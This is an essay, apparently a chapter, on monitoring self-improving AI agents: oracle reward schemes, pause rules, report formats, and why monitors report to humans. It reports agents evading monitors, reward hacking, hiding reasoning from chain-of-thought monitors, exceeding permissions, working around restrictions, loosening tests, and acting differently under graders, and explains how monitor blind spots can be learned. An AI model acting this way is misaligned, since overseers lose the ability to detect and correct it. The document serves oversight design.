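The reward is therefore R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score when the oracle states the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)², which penalises the squared error. The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to manipulate readers with it. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

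In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If a prediction was public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for 6 that received a prediction of 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

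An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do better to predict 10.5, because the company would then make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The prediction would be perfectly accurate, and announcing it would have added 4.5 to the company's profit.

Answering as if nobody will read the report limits a monitor less than it might seem, because an overseer who asks whether version 12 will leak data mostly wants to know what will happen if nobody steps in. The other limits are more serious. The automatic check has to establish whether the monitor was right, but if a program could reliably tell whether an edit was faulty, there would be little need for the monitor. The overseer also has to leave some verdicts unread, including some on faulty edits. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, so the overseer can't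 have a second monitor check the edits whose verdicts go unread.

The monitor would also learn slowly. If an agent attempted self-edits as often as Hope does and the system hid 1% of the verdicts, a monitor trained this way would have only about 15 cases to learn from after more than five months.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a variant that needs less computation, in which people ask the Scientist AI for a probability on the assumption that its answer has no influence. A second copy could then judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. The researchers warn that if the assumption contradicts information the system already has, the probability is undefined and any answer could pass as correct.

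Armstrong and O'Rourke also recommend a simpler precaution for oracles whose answers people do read: asking only questions whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing them. For example, an overseer could ask whether an edit removed a password check, because reading the answer does not change it. Asking whether the edit will cause trouble next month would not meet this condition, because the overseer may read the report and prevent the trouble. A judgement-only monitor is therefore better suited to reporting what the agent has done than to forecasting what will happen.

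### What a delay costs

The main objection to a monitor that cannot act is that it relies on a human to respond, and that person may be asleep when the report arrives. If the agent takes time T to produce each new version and the human responds after delay D, the agent will have produced about D/T further versions by then.

Suppose an agent takes one hour to produce each new version of itself. If the monitor flags version 10 at 11 p.m., just as that version starts work, and the overseer responds 8.5 hours later, at 7.30 a.m., the agent will have finished versions 11 to 18 and half of version 19. If the overseer is away from 5 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent will produce 64 versions.

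Some agents change more slowly. Hope averaged about one code change every three and a half hours, so it would make only about two more by morning. But T, the time each new version takes, may shrink as an agent improves. If the first new version took an hour and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the agent would produce 18 versions overnight.

Restoring the code of version 9 is easy if somebody kept a copy. The rollback also has to deal with everything that versions 10 to 18 left behind:

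- **Memory.** The later versions have stored notes, some of them lessons from jobs that a faulty version did. The overseer can restore the old memory and lose the good notes, or sort through the new ones by hand.
- **Weights.** If the agent retrained itself, the overseer needs a saved copy of the old weights. Any training data that the faulty versions produced have to go as well, or the next round of training may bring the fault back.
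- **Scores.** If the fault raised version 10's score, restoring version 9 is not enough, because a loop like SICA's may simply pick version 10 from its archive again.
- **Descendants.** In a system like SICA, some of versions 11 to 18 may descend from an older, sound version and be worth keeping. The overseer can tell only if the records show which version produced which.
- **The outside world.** A rollback cannot unsend a message or recover data that someone has already copied.

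A quick response does not always solve the last of these. Lu and Bengio retell an ABC News story about an Australian who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front. The user asked it to reverse this immediately, but it could not restore the reservation.

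Delay can also continue long after someone has seen the evidence. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents in an evaluation were communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation, but did not understand how serious this was. The evaluations continued until security monitoring triggered a wider investigation on 19 July. An agent that produced a new version every hour would have made nearly 1,200 in those seven weeks.

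### Monitors that may block

A monitor that can stop an action before it happens avoids much of the trouble with one that can only report to a human. In *Supervisor Agents Don't Exist Yet*, Halder (2026) argues for a separate process inside the agent's own cycle that would check every proposed action before it takes effect. The process could allow the action, redirect the agent, flag the action for a human or stop it. SICA's supervising model checks on work already under way and does not approve each action first, so it is not quite what Halder means.

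Watcher comes closer. When a coding agent tries to run a command or change a file, Watcher puts the request through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules approve familiar safe commands and send certain others, such as deleting a whole folder, straight to a human.
2. A small, fast model looks at the remaining requests, along with the user's latest message, and approves those that are clearly safe.
3. A larger model scores the doubtful ones, using more of the session and the human's recent decisions.
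4. If the score reaches a threshold that the user has set, a human decides. The default for tools that change things is 6.

Apollo Research says that most safe actions clear these checks in under two seconds and that Watcher typically adds 1–5% to the time a job takes. These are the company's figures for its own product, but they suggest that checking actions in advance need not slow an agent down much.

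Watcher also has trailing monitors, which periodically review a stretch of the session and score it from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, with 10 the worst. The dimensions are claiming to have finished too early, ignoring the user's corrections, fixing the wrong problem, going beyond the task, inventing information, breaking working code, exploring without getting anything done, repeating failed attempts, and violating the required workflow or undermining oversight. In Apollo Research's example, a user asks an agent to repair a login fault. The agent also starts reorganising other code and rewriting the tests, then announces that everything works. The monitor scores this 7 for going beyond the task and 6 for claiming to have finished too early.

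Apollo Research says a blocking monitor should check an action before it runs if that action alone could do irreversible harm. Trailing monitors should handle problems that emerge over many steps. This division is sensible for ordinary coding but harder to apply to self-improvement, because an edit to the agent's own code is easy to reverse at first and harder to reverse after eight more versions have built on it.

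Blocking also does little about faults that no single step reveals. For example, one coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests because of bug-fixing strategies that looked harmless. An operator who blocks the few irreversible actions might therefore still need a monitor that reads everything else.

The trailing monitors come fairly close to only judging, since a human can read their scores and explanations on a screen. But Watcher can also insert a suggestion into the agent's context when a score is high enough, and Apollo Research says agents generally follow these suggestions. The operator would have to switch that feature off for Watcher to report only to a human.

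### A pause rule

As a compromise between reporting and blocking, a human can decide in advance that a certain verdict, for instance a score of 8 or more, will pause the agent. A short program that neither the agent nor the monitor can change compares each score with the threshold and pauses the agent if the score reaches it. Only the overseer can then restart the agent.

The 2026 design for Scientist AI divides the work in a similar way. The Predictor estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm, and separate code that people can audit withholds the answer if the risk passes a fixed threshold. The code measures the risk as the log-odds of harm if it releases the answer minus the log-odds if it does not, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3. An increase from 45% to 50%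 gives a difference of only 0.2, although it is more than five times as large in percentage points. With a threshold of 2, the code would withhold the first answer and release the second. Whoever sets a rule like this should work through some cases before relying on it.

A monitor whose verdict can trigger a pause is, strictly speaking, no longer judgement-only. If a score of 8 always stops the agent, the monitor can stop it by giving an 8. But the monitor has no permission to act on the agent directly and does not decide what follows from a score, and the human who set the rule can answer for it. Lu and Bengio allow for both arrangements, since their silent monitor may report to an independent human or to an external control mechanism.

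Whether a monitor only judges depends largely on how people train it. A monitor rewarded only for accuracy can reasonably be compared to a thermometer wired to a boiler's safety switch, which only measures temperature even though its reading can shut the boiler down. But a monitor, unlike a thermometer, can learn. If training rewards it for what happens after its verdicts, it may learn to give an 8 whenever a pause would be useful, and the score would no longer be a judgement about the edit.

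The rule introduces a new harm, needless pauses, which can take up a lot of time. Suppose the agent makes its 1,000 edits at one an hour, all 65 flags trigger a pause, and each pause lasts 8.5 hours. The agent is then paused for about 550 hours, more than a third of the total time, and false alarms account for about 415 of those hours. In return, no new versions build on the 16 faults that the monitor caught. Without the rule, the agent could have built about eight versions on top of each fault by the time the overseer responded. A higher threshold would save time but let more faults carry into later versions.

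The rule is less disruptive if it pauses only the self-improvement. The last version that the overseer accepted can keep doing ordinary work while the flagged one is on hold. This also avoids stopping an agent halfway through a job, which can do damage, for example by leaving a database half updated.

A pause rule might have helped OpenAI in May 2026. Unauthorised internet access is easy to specify in advance, and a program can respond to it before anyone has worked out what the access means. The same rule would have stopped the evaluations over harmless configuration errors, and the people running the evaluations would have had to resist switching it off.

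## Why the monitor reports to the human and not to the agent

If a monitor finds a security hole in version 12 of an agent, it reports the hole only to the human overseer, even though the agent could probably repair it faster. It doesn't tell the agent because a self-improving agent may learn the wrong thing from the finding.

A self-improving agent keeps the changes that improve its results. If the monitor's verdicts count as results, the agent can improve them either by producing fewer faults or by producing faults that the monitor tends to miss. An improvement process based only on the verdicts cannot distinguish between the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to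 the right, which worked as well as looking for the coin as long as the coin stayed there. Similarly, passing review is equivalent to writing sound code only if the monitor makes no mistakes.

An agent that sees the monitor's reports can learn to evade the monitor without intending to deceive anyone. If the monitor checks short files well and long ones badly, an agent that keeps whatever the monitor doesn't flag may end up writing longer files.

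### What repeated attempts do to a good monitor

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of faulty versions, half the miss rate of the invented monitor that read 1,000 edits. If each miss is an independent accident, the chance that the monitor catches all of k faulty versions is 0.9^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

P = 1 − 0.9^k

This is 65% for ten faulty versions. If an agent attempted self-edits as often as Hope does and 2% of them were faulty, it would produce ten faulty versions in under eight weeks.

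But misses are rarely independent, because a monitor that overlooks a kind of fault once will probably overlook it again. The table shows the chance that at least one of k versions gets through if they all contain the same kind of fault and the monitor still misses 10% of faults on average.

| Faulty versions | Independent misses | Partly correlated misses | Fully correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
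| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 46% | 10% |

In both correlated cases, a tenth of all faults fall into a blind spot. When misses are partly correlated, the monitor overlooks 91% of the faults in the blind spot and 1% of the others. When misses are fully correlated, it overlooks every fault in the blind spot and no others.

When the monitor's misses are correlated, an agent that sees the verdicts can learn which faults get through, even though correlation cuts the chance of at least one miss in ten versions from 65% to 10%. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of fault, and the monitor always catches nine and always misses one. If an agent never learns the verdicts and produces 100 faulty versions at random, about ten get through. A second agent learns each verdict, avoids every kind of fault the monitor has flagged, and repeats the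 first kind that passes. The monitor flags between zero and nine of its versions, 4.5 on average, before the agent finds the kind that passes, so about 95 of its 100 faulty versions get through.

The example shows how a monitor can come to miss nearly all of an agent's faults without changing at all, though no real agent would learn this neatly and most faults are accidental. The monitor would still catch 90% of faults in a fixed test set, but its recall on the agent's actual faults would have dropped to about 5%. The overseer would see a handful of reports and then none, just as they would if the agent had stopped producing faults.

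If the monitor misses faulty edits at random, there is no blind spot to find, but an agent can still benefit from trying again. With a 10% miss rate, a faulty edit that the agent submits ten times has a 65% chance of passing at least once. The overseer can prevent this by letting an earlier flag stand when the agent resubmits much the same edit.

A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of faulty versions independently, both will miss 1%, which cuts the chance that at least one of ten faulty versions gets past them to about 10%. If they miss the same faulty versions, the second adds nothing. UK AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

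### Training against a monitor

The best evidence that feeding a monitor's verdicts back to the agent can make the monitor less reliable comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Models sometimes score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A natural remedy is to have a monitor read every attempt and deduct points for hacks.

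Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can backfire. The penalty discourages those hacks, but undetected ones still earn as much reward as before, so a monitor that is useful early in training may later miss the model's hacks. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports experiments with simple programs as monitors, in which penalties stopped the hacks that the programs detected but the models still learned others.

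In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought could keep misbehaving while its reasoning no longer showed it. This is worse than losing one monitor, because every other monitor and human investigators can also use the chain of thought as evidence.

Researchers have since examined how much a monitor's verdicts reveal to the model it watches. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three settings where it could cheat: writing code, answering medical questions and writing biographies. In the coding setting, the model could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. Monitors that passed more information to the model through the reward suppressed cheating more, but the model also evaded them more often. Adding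 easier problems to the training could also reduce cheating, which is encouraging because it doesn't make a monitor less effective.

These results come from a small model that repeatedly received rewards from a monitor. An agent that edits its scaffold about nine times a day gets far less feedback, so it should learn a monitor's weaknesses more slowly. But a capable agent may need less feedback, since it can read a verdict and reason about what caused it.

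Training on graded tasks can also make an agent behave differently when a grader seems to be present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests from ordinary users, as a normal version would. It stopped refusing some of these requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment. A monitor that looks like a grader may therefore not observe the agent's usual behaviour.

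AI companies already apply part of this lesson. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what developers should document before they continue a frontier training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation, so some graders may still see it. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their tests, so graders' verdicts on what a model does would still influence training.

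### How verdicts leak

Cutting the direct line between monitor and agent leaves several indirect ones, and some of them are hard to notice.

A monitor's verdict can reach the training reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several occasions on which Anthropic exposed models' chains of thought to the training signal. In the most recent, a technical error affected about 8% of the chains of thought and went unnoticed through the training of three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, and before that a miscommunication exposed Opus 4's reasoning.

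OpenAI found the same problem when it built a system to detect it in past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's argument that this did little damage. OpenAI had shown that seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that its overall measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewers mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news had caused them.

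The reviewers' remaining worry is about rare events. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be about 15 in every million training attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average scores would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewers put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this general kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't easily rule it out, because the risk depends heavily on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential.

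The reviewers suspect that two other routes matter more than the accident. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the chain of thought could pass from one model to the next. Rewarding a model for its visible outputs can also change its reasoning, even if no grader reads that reasoning. A rule against showing graders the chain of thought doesn't block either route.

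An agent like SICA picks its best past version from an archive and studies the others for ideas. If the overseer deletes every version in which the monitor found a real fault, the agent never reads a report, but the reports still shape it through selection, because each new version descends from ones that passed. If the overseer instead leaves the rejected versions in the archive with a mark or a lower score, the agent can learn more by comparing them with the accepted ones and working out what the monitor flags. Moving the rejected versions to storage that the agent cannot read prevents this comparison but not the selection.

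Verdicts can reach the agent through shared memory. An agent that stores a note such as "my last change to the login tool disappeared" has recorded a verdict, even if nobody told it why. The overseer's comments can also end up in a project file that the agent reads. L3M's Log keeps everything after a rollback, which helps investigators, but an agent that can read its own Log may learn which versions a human undid.

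When the overseer repairs a fault, adds a test or rewrites the agent's instructions, the correction contains some of what the monitor found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a deliberate example. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring of whole runs, then restored limited access.

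The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credits OpenAI for taking the model down but compares patching one problem after another to sitting on a time bomb. His argument is similar to Hu and colleagues', except that a person takes the place of the automatic penalty. If developers repair only the faults their monitors find, the faults that remain will increasingly be ones the monitors can't find. But the new tests and monitoring should also help developers find more faults, so the risk depends on whether detection improves faster than the agent's faults change.

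Monitors should report to the human overseer because this lets a person choose how much information reaches the agent. A human who acts on the reports will always leak something, but the leak can be very small. A decision to keep or undo one version carries at most one bit of information, while a hundred-word explanation takes up nearly 5,000 bits.

### What silence costs

The case against withholding feedback is that it leaves known faults uncorrected. An agent that isn't told about its first security hole may well write the same one again, and the overseer has to fix it each time. Withholding feedback is even worse in reinforcement learning, because a successful hack earns a reward and the model learns to repeat it. Wong and colleagues' results support both sides, since the monitors that revealed the most also suppressed the most cheating.

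How much to tell the agent should probably depend on the fault. If the agent keeps writing slow code, telling it will save a lot of work, and it matters little if the monitor becomes worse at spotting slow code. If the agent makes an edit that removes a safety check, keeping a monitor that can catch the next such edit is more important than saving work.

The overseer can also filter what the agent learns. If a monitor flags a tool that accepts any file name, the overseer can confirm the fault and add a general instruction that all tools must check their inputs. The agent learns what good code looks like without learning which detail alerted the monitor. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports a similar rule for people who audit the contractors rating ChatGPT's answers. The auditors are not allowed to tell contractors why they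 suspect them of using AI, because contractors who know the signs can hide them more easily.

It also helps if the overseer waits and combines a week's findings into a few general instructions, because the agent will then find it hard to connect an instruction with a particular edit. But a serious fault can't wait a week, and undoing a version right away shows the agent which one had the fault.

The overseer can also use two monitors and correct the agent using only the first one's findings. Suppose both monitors flag 5% of edits at the start, and the first flags only 1% after three months. If the second monitor's rate has also fallen to 1%, the agent has probably improved, but if it is still 5%, the agent may have learned to satisfy the first monitor. Some faults that only the second monitor finds would stay in place, so the overseer would have to make exceptions for dangerous ones.

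Researchers have also tried to use verdicts in training without rewarding evasion. Hu and colleagues' method, GRAFT, gives the model a small, removable set of extra weights. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only these weights, and the reward stays the same. Developers remove the extra weights after training and, ideally, the bad behaviour with them. In experiments, this could prevent even hacks that the monitors could not detect, while the model still learned its intended task. The researchers tested only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also puts the monitor's verdicts back into the improvement process, though it gives the model less reason to evade them.

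Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra round of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its eventual output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has none to evade. It improved monitorability in all three kinds of deliberately degraded model that the team tested, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. An operator could try this on a self-improving agent that has become hard to read, but training against a monitor and counting on undoing the damage later would be risky.

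### A supervisor between principal and agent

Economists have long studied a similar arrangement among people. A principal wants work done, an agent does it and knows more about it than the principal, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. Here the overseer is the principal and the monitor is the supervisor.

In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion in hierarchies, a supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about an agent that the principal cannot get directly, and the agent may pay the supervisor to keep it quiet. If hiding a fault is worth 100 dollars to the agent, it will pay up to 100 dollars for silence, so the principal has to offer the supervisor more than that for the evidence, in addition to paying for the supervisor's time.

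Bribery, the most obvious form of collusion, is less of a concern with an AI monitor, because it has no use for a bribe and what it gains from a verdict depends on how people trained it. But a monitor can still be too lenient with an agent without any agreement between them. If people reward both systems when a project goes well, both benefit when the monitor reports no problems. Two copies of the same model might also judge an edit the same way, and make the same mistakes, without communicating.

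Reporting only to the human does help guard against an actual deal between the agent and the monitor, because a deal needs messages in both directions. The agent can put text in front of a read-only monitor, but the monitor has no direct way to reply. If the monitor's verdicts leak, they can act as replies, because the agent can see which texts led to favourable verdicts.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. An AI monitor is limited in the same way only if it has to cite log entries that the overseer can check. It could still hide a fault by passing the edit that contains it, so someone also has to read a sample of the edits it passed.

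Roland Strausz argued in 1997 that a principal may delegate monitoring instead of doing it herself partly because delegation lets her set separate rewards for doing the work and for checking it. A principal who checks the work herself may have little to gain from an honest check, for instance if she owes the agent a bonus for good results.

This reason applies well to AI monitors. An overseer who wants the agent's next version soon has a motive not to look too closely at the current one. People can train a monitor for accuracy alone, so it need not share that motive. But a monitor does not respond to pay as a human supervisor does. An employee may work differently after learning that honest reports now earn a bonus, while a monitor with fixed weights goes on doing what its training taught it. The overseer therefore has to measure the monitor's accuracy and cannot rely on incentives to ensure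 it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory to AI agents and warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and work at superhuman speed and scale. An AI monitor can match that speed, but its own decisions may also be hard to interpret.

### Internal audit

Companies already have internal auditors, who read widely and judge what they find but leave the decisions to others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as independent assurance about how an organisation governs itself and manages its risks. The auditors should have unrestricted access to internal information, and they report directly to the board, so a manager whose department does badly in an audit can't simply keep the report from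 the board.

Auditors resemble the monitor in their independence, but less so in their secrecy. They normally discuss their findings with the managers they audit, because those managers have to fix the problems. Managers can also learn to pass audits, but a department audited once a year gets only ten chances to learn in a decade. An agent that edits itself as often as Hope does would get that many in little more than a day. Auditors can also change their questions between visits more easily than an overseer can replace a monitor between edits.

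Gomez and colleagues consider auditing AI companies at three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the company's decision-making. System-level audits would cover logging, access controls and monitoring. An auditor could check whether a monitor's findings ever reach a reward, an archive or a memory file, which is the sort of thing that went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI. Internal auditors would be better suited to this check than to judging individual edits. It requires ordinary information security skills more than scarce AI expertise, and its findings stay current longer than the results of model tests.

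The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require an internal audit team to do this. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. Employees are a smaller security risk, and outsiders are less dependent on the company they are judging.

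AI companies already have some of these structures. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model is safe enough to move to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The board therefore sees the larger decisions but doesn't necessarily receive a monitor's findings. The word "may" also leaves the company a good deal of discretion over whether the group reviews a decision.

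### The cost of a single recipient

A monitor that reports only to one overseer depends entirely on that person, who may be ill, overloaded with reports, or in charge of the project that a report would delay. In the example of 1,000 edits, the monitor caught 16 of the 20 real faults, a recall of 80%. Suppose the overseer wrongly dismisses a quarter of those 16. Only 12 of the 20 faults, or 60%, are then dealt with. A second reader who makes independent mistakes at the same rate would catch three of the four dismissed faults, bringing the figure to 75%. Adding more readers could not raise it above 80%, because they see only the faults that the monitor reports.

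OpenAI deals with absent overseers partly by using teams of responders. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the live internet during training in September 2026, the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an OpenAI rule that halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so the process stops even if nobody answers.

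A default does not help when the recipient reads the report but would rather not act on it. OpenAI's guidelines call for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve training. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* argues for adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse approval is not concentrated at one level of management.

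Outside assessors could be another check. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, and one of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions. The assessors will have access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, so they could notice if someone had ignored a serious finding.

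Each extra person who receives the monitor's reports is another route by which their content could reach the agent. If five engineers who work on the agent read every report, they will naturally write better tests, clearer instructions and more careful training tasks, and much of the reports' content will reach the agent through that work. An auditor or outside assessor who has no part in building the agent adds less of this risk and is also less likely to want the next version finished quickly.

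## What a report contains and who receives it

A useful report lets the overseer check the finding in a few minutes and decide what to do about it. An overseer who receives only the message "version 41 looks risky" still has to read version 41 to find out why.

Take an invented agent that repairs software and produces a new version of itself every hour. One of its tools edits files, and a test checks that the tool leaves the rest of each file alone. In version 41, the agent loosens this test. The monitor's report might look like this:

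| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version read | 41, made from version 40 at 14.05 on 3 March |
| Changes since version 40 | The file-editing tool (38 lines) and its test (1 line) |
| Finding | The agent loosened a test that its new code was failing |
| Evidence | Test file, line 88. Old: fail if more than 0 other lines change. New: fail if more than 5 other lines change. Log entry 2,207: the new tool fails the old test after deleting a line it should have kept |
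| Severity | 3 out of 4 |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Innocent explanation | The new tool also tidies spacing, so the old test could fail over harmless changes. This does not account for the deleted line |
| Not read | Log entries 2,150 to 2,163, missing from the file |
| Monitor | Version 7, with the instructions of 12 February |

An ordinary program can fill in the versions and the list of changes, because this requires no judgement. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that incident reports name the exact model and system version, the tools and their versions, and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can reproduce what happened. With a self-improving agent, someone has to record these details immediately, because newer versions may have replaced the version involved by the time anyone investigates.

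The evidence should be a quotation with its location. The safest method is for the monitor to give only the location and a program to copy the lines from the log, so that the monitor can't misquote them. But quotations show the overseer the agent's text, which a verdict alone would not. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company. They argue that even a careful reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before or alongside its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They had no data from inside a company to test this, but the precaution takes little effort. The report can show the changed lines and test results and leave the agent's explanation in the log for the overseer to read afterwards.

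Severity and confidence need separate fields, because a single score would hide the difference between a probable nuisance and a possible disaster. Confidence is the probability that the finding is true. Severity is how bad it would be if it were, perhaps on a scale like this:

1. The change wastes time or money.
2. It makes the agent's work worse, but restoring an earlier version would fix it.
3. It weakens a test, a log, a permission or another safeguard.
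4. It could do harm that nobody can reverse, or harm people outside the project.

The monitor should look for the best innocent explanation and check whether the evidence fits it, partly because the explanation can change the remedy. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an agent at OpenAI that was refused access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them. The monitor can use Ezell and colleagues' framework as a checklist, which covers the system itself (such as its training or standing instructions), the circumstances (such as an unclear task or a broken tool), and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

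A report can easily leave out what the monitor did not read, and the overseer may then assume that it read everything. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) examined the monitoring figures in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One monitor read 25% of the important tool calls from common coding scaffolds, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If an agent did something wrong 100 times in that other traffic, a random sample of 0.2% would have an 18% chance of including at least one instance.

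The monitor's version matters because a new monitor can make an unchanged agent look different. In its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that one monitor flagged 0.3% of internal traffic in an early period and that its successor, which reasons before it answers, later flagged 1%. An overseer who didn't know about the switch might have concluded that the agents were misbehaving about three times as often.

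### Reporting that there is nothing to report

If a monitor sends reports only when it finds something, an overseer who receives no reports can't tell whether the monitor found nothing or stopped working. The hypothetical monitor that read 1,000 edits flagged 65 of them. At that rate, if the agent makes nine edits a day, the monitor will flag nothing on about 55% of days and in about 5% of five-day periods. If it crashed, the overseer might reasonably suspect nothing for five days.

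A monitor should report even when it has no findings, and each report should state how much it read. A report might read, "Read edits 212 to 220, nine out of nine, up to log entry 48,310. No findings. Nothing unread. Monitor version 7." A separate program can count the agent's edits and alert the overseer if its count differs from the monitor's or the report is late.

The count does not reveal whether a monitor that reads everything has stopped detecting faults, perhaps because of a bad update. To test for this, the overseer can occasionally slip an edit with a known fault into what the monitor reads, while keeping it out of the agent's own archive. If the monitor reports no finding on that edit, the overseer should distrust its other clean reports.

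In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a letter to the company, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that the largest gap was in evaluations run by outside organisations. For those evaluations, a lack of alerts was very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

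### Now, tomorrow or on file

The monitor can report a finding in one of three ways. It can escalate the finding immediately, interrupting the overseer at night if necessary. It can include the finding in a periodic summary sent at a fixed time, such as every morning. Or it can leave the finding in the stored record, which contains everything and which nobody needs to read until a question comes up.

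One way to sort findings is to compare the cost of interrupting the overseer with the cost of waiting. The finding should go to the overseer immediately if

p × H > c

where p is the monitor's confidence, H is the extra harm that waiting for the next summary would do if the finding is true, and c is the cost of an interruption. Suppose an interruption costs half an hour of the overseer's time. If a severity 3 fault would take two more hours to repair by morning, because later versions have built on it, the overseer should hear about it at any confidence above 0.5/2, or 25%. If a severity 4 fault would do harm equivalent to 50 hours of work, the threshold is 1%. For lesser faults, waiting usually costs less than the interruption would.

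With some equally rough cut-offs for the daily summary, this gives the following rule:

| Severity | Escalate immediately | Put in the daily summary | Store only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confidence above 1% | All others | None |
| 3 | Confidence above 25% | 5% to 25% | Below 5% |
| 2 | None | Confidence above 25% | 25% or below |
| 1 | None | A count of cases | Details |

The report on version 41 has a severity of 3 and a confidence of 80%, so it goes to the overseer at once. A separate program should apply the rule, so that the monitor only has to judge the edit. The number of interruptions will depend on the number of false alarms, and an overseer may have to adjust the thresholds after a few weeks.

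The program should probably treat a missing or incomplete report from the monitor as a severity 3 finding with full confidence, since a safeguard has certainly stopped working. When the monitor detects the same unexplained behaviour again, the program should probably also raise its severity by one level and attach the earlier report, because people who see only one instance can easily take it for a technical oddity.

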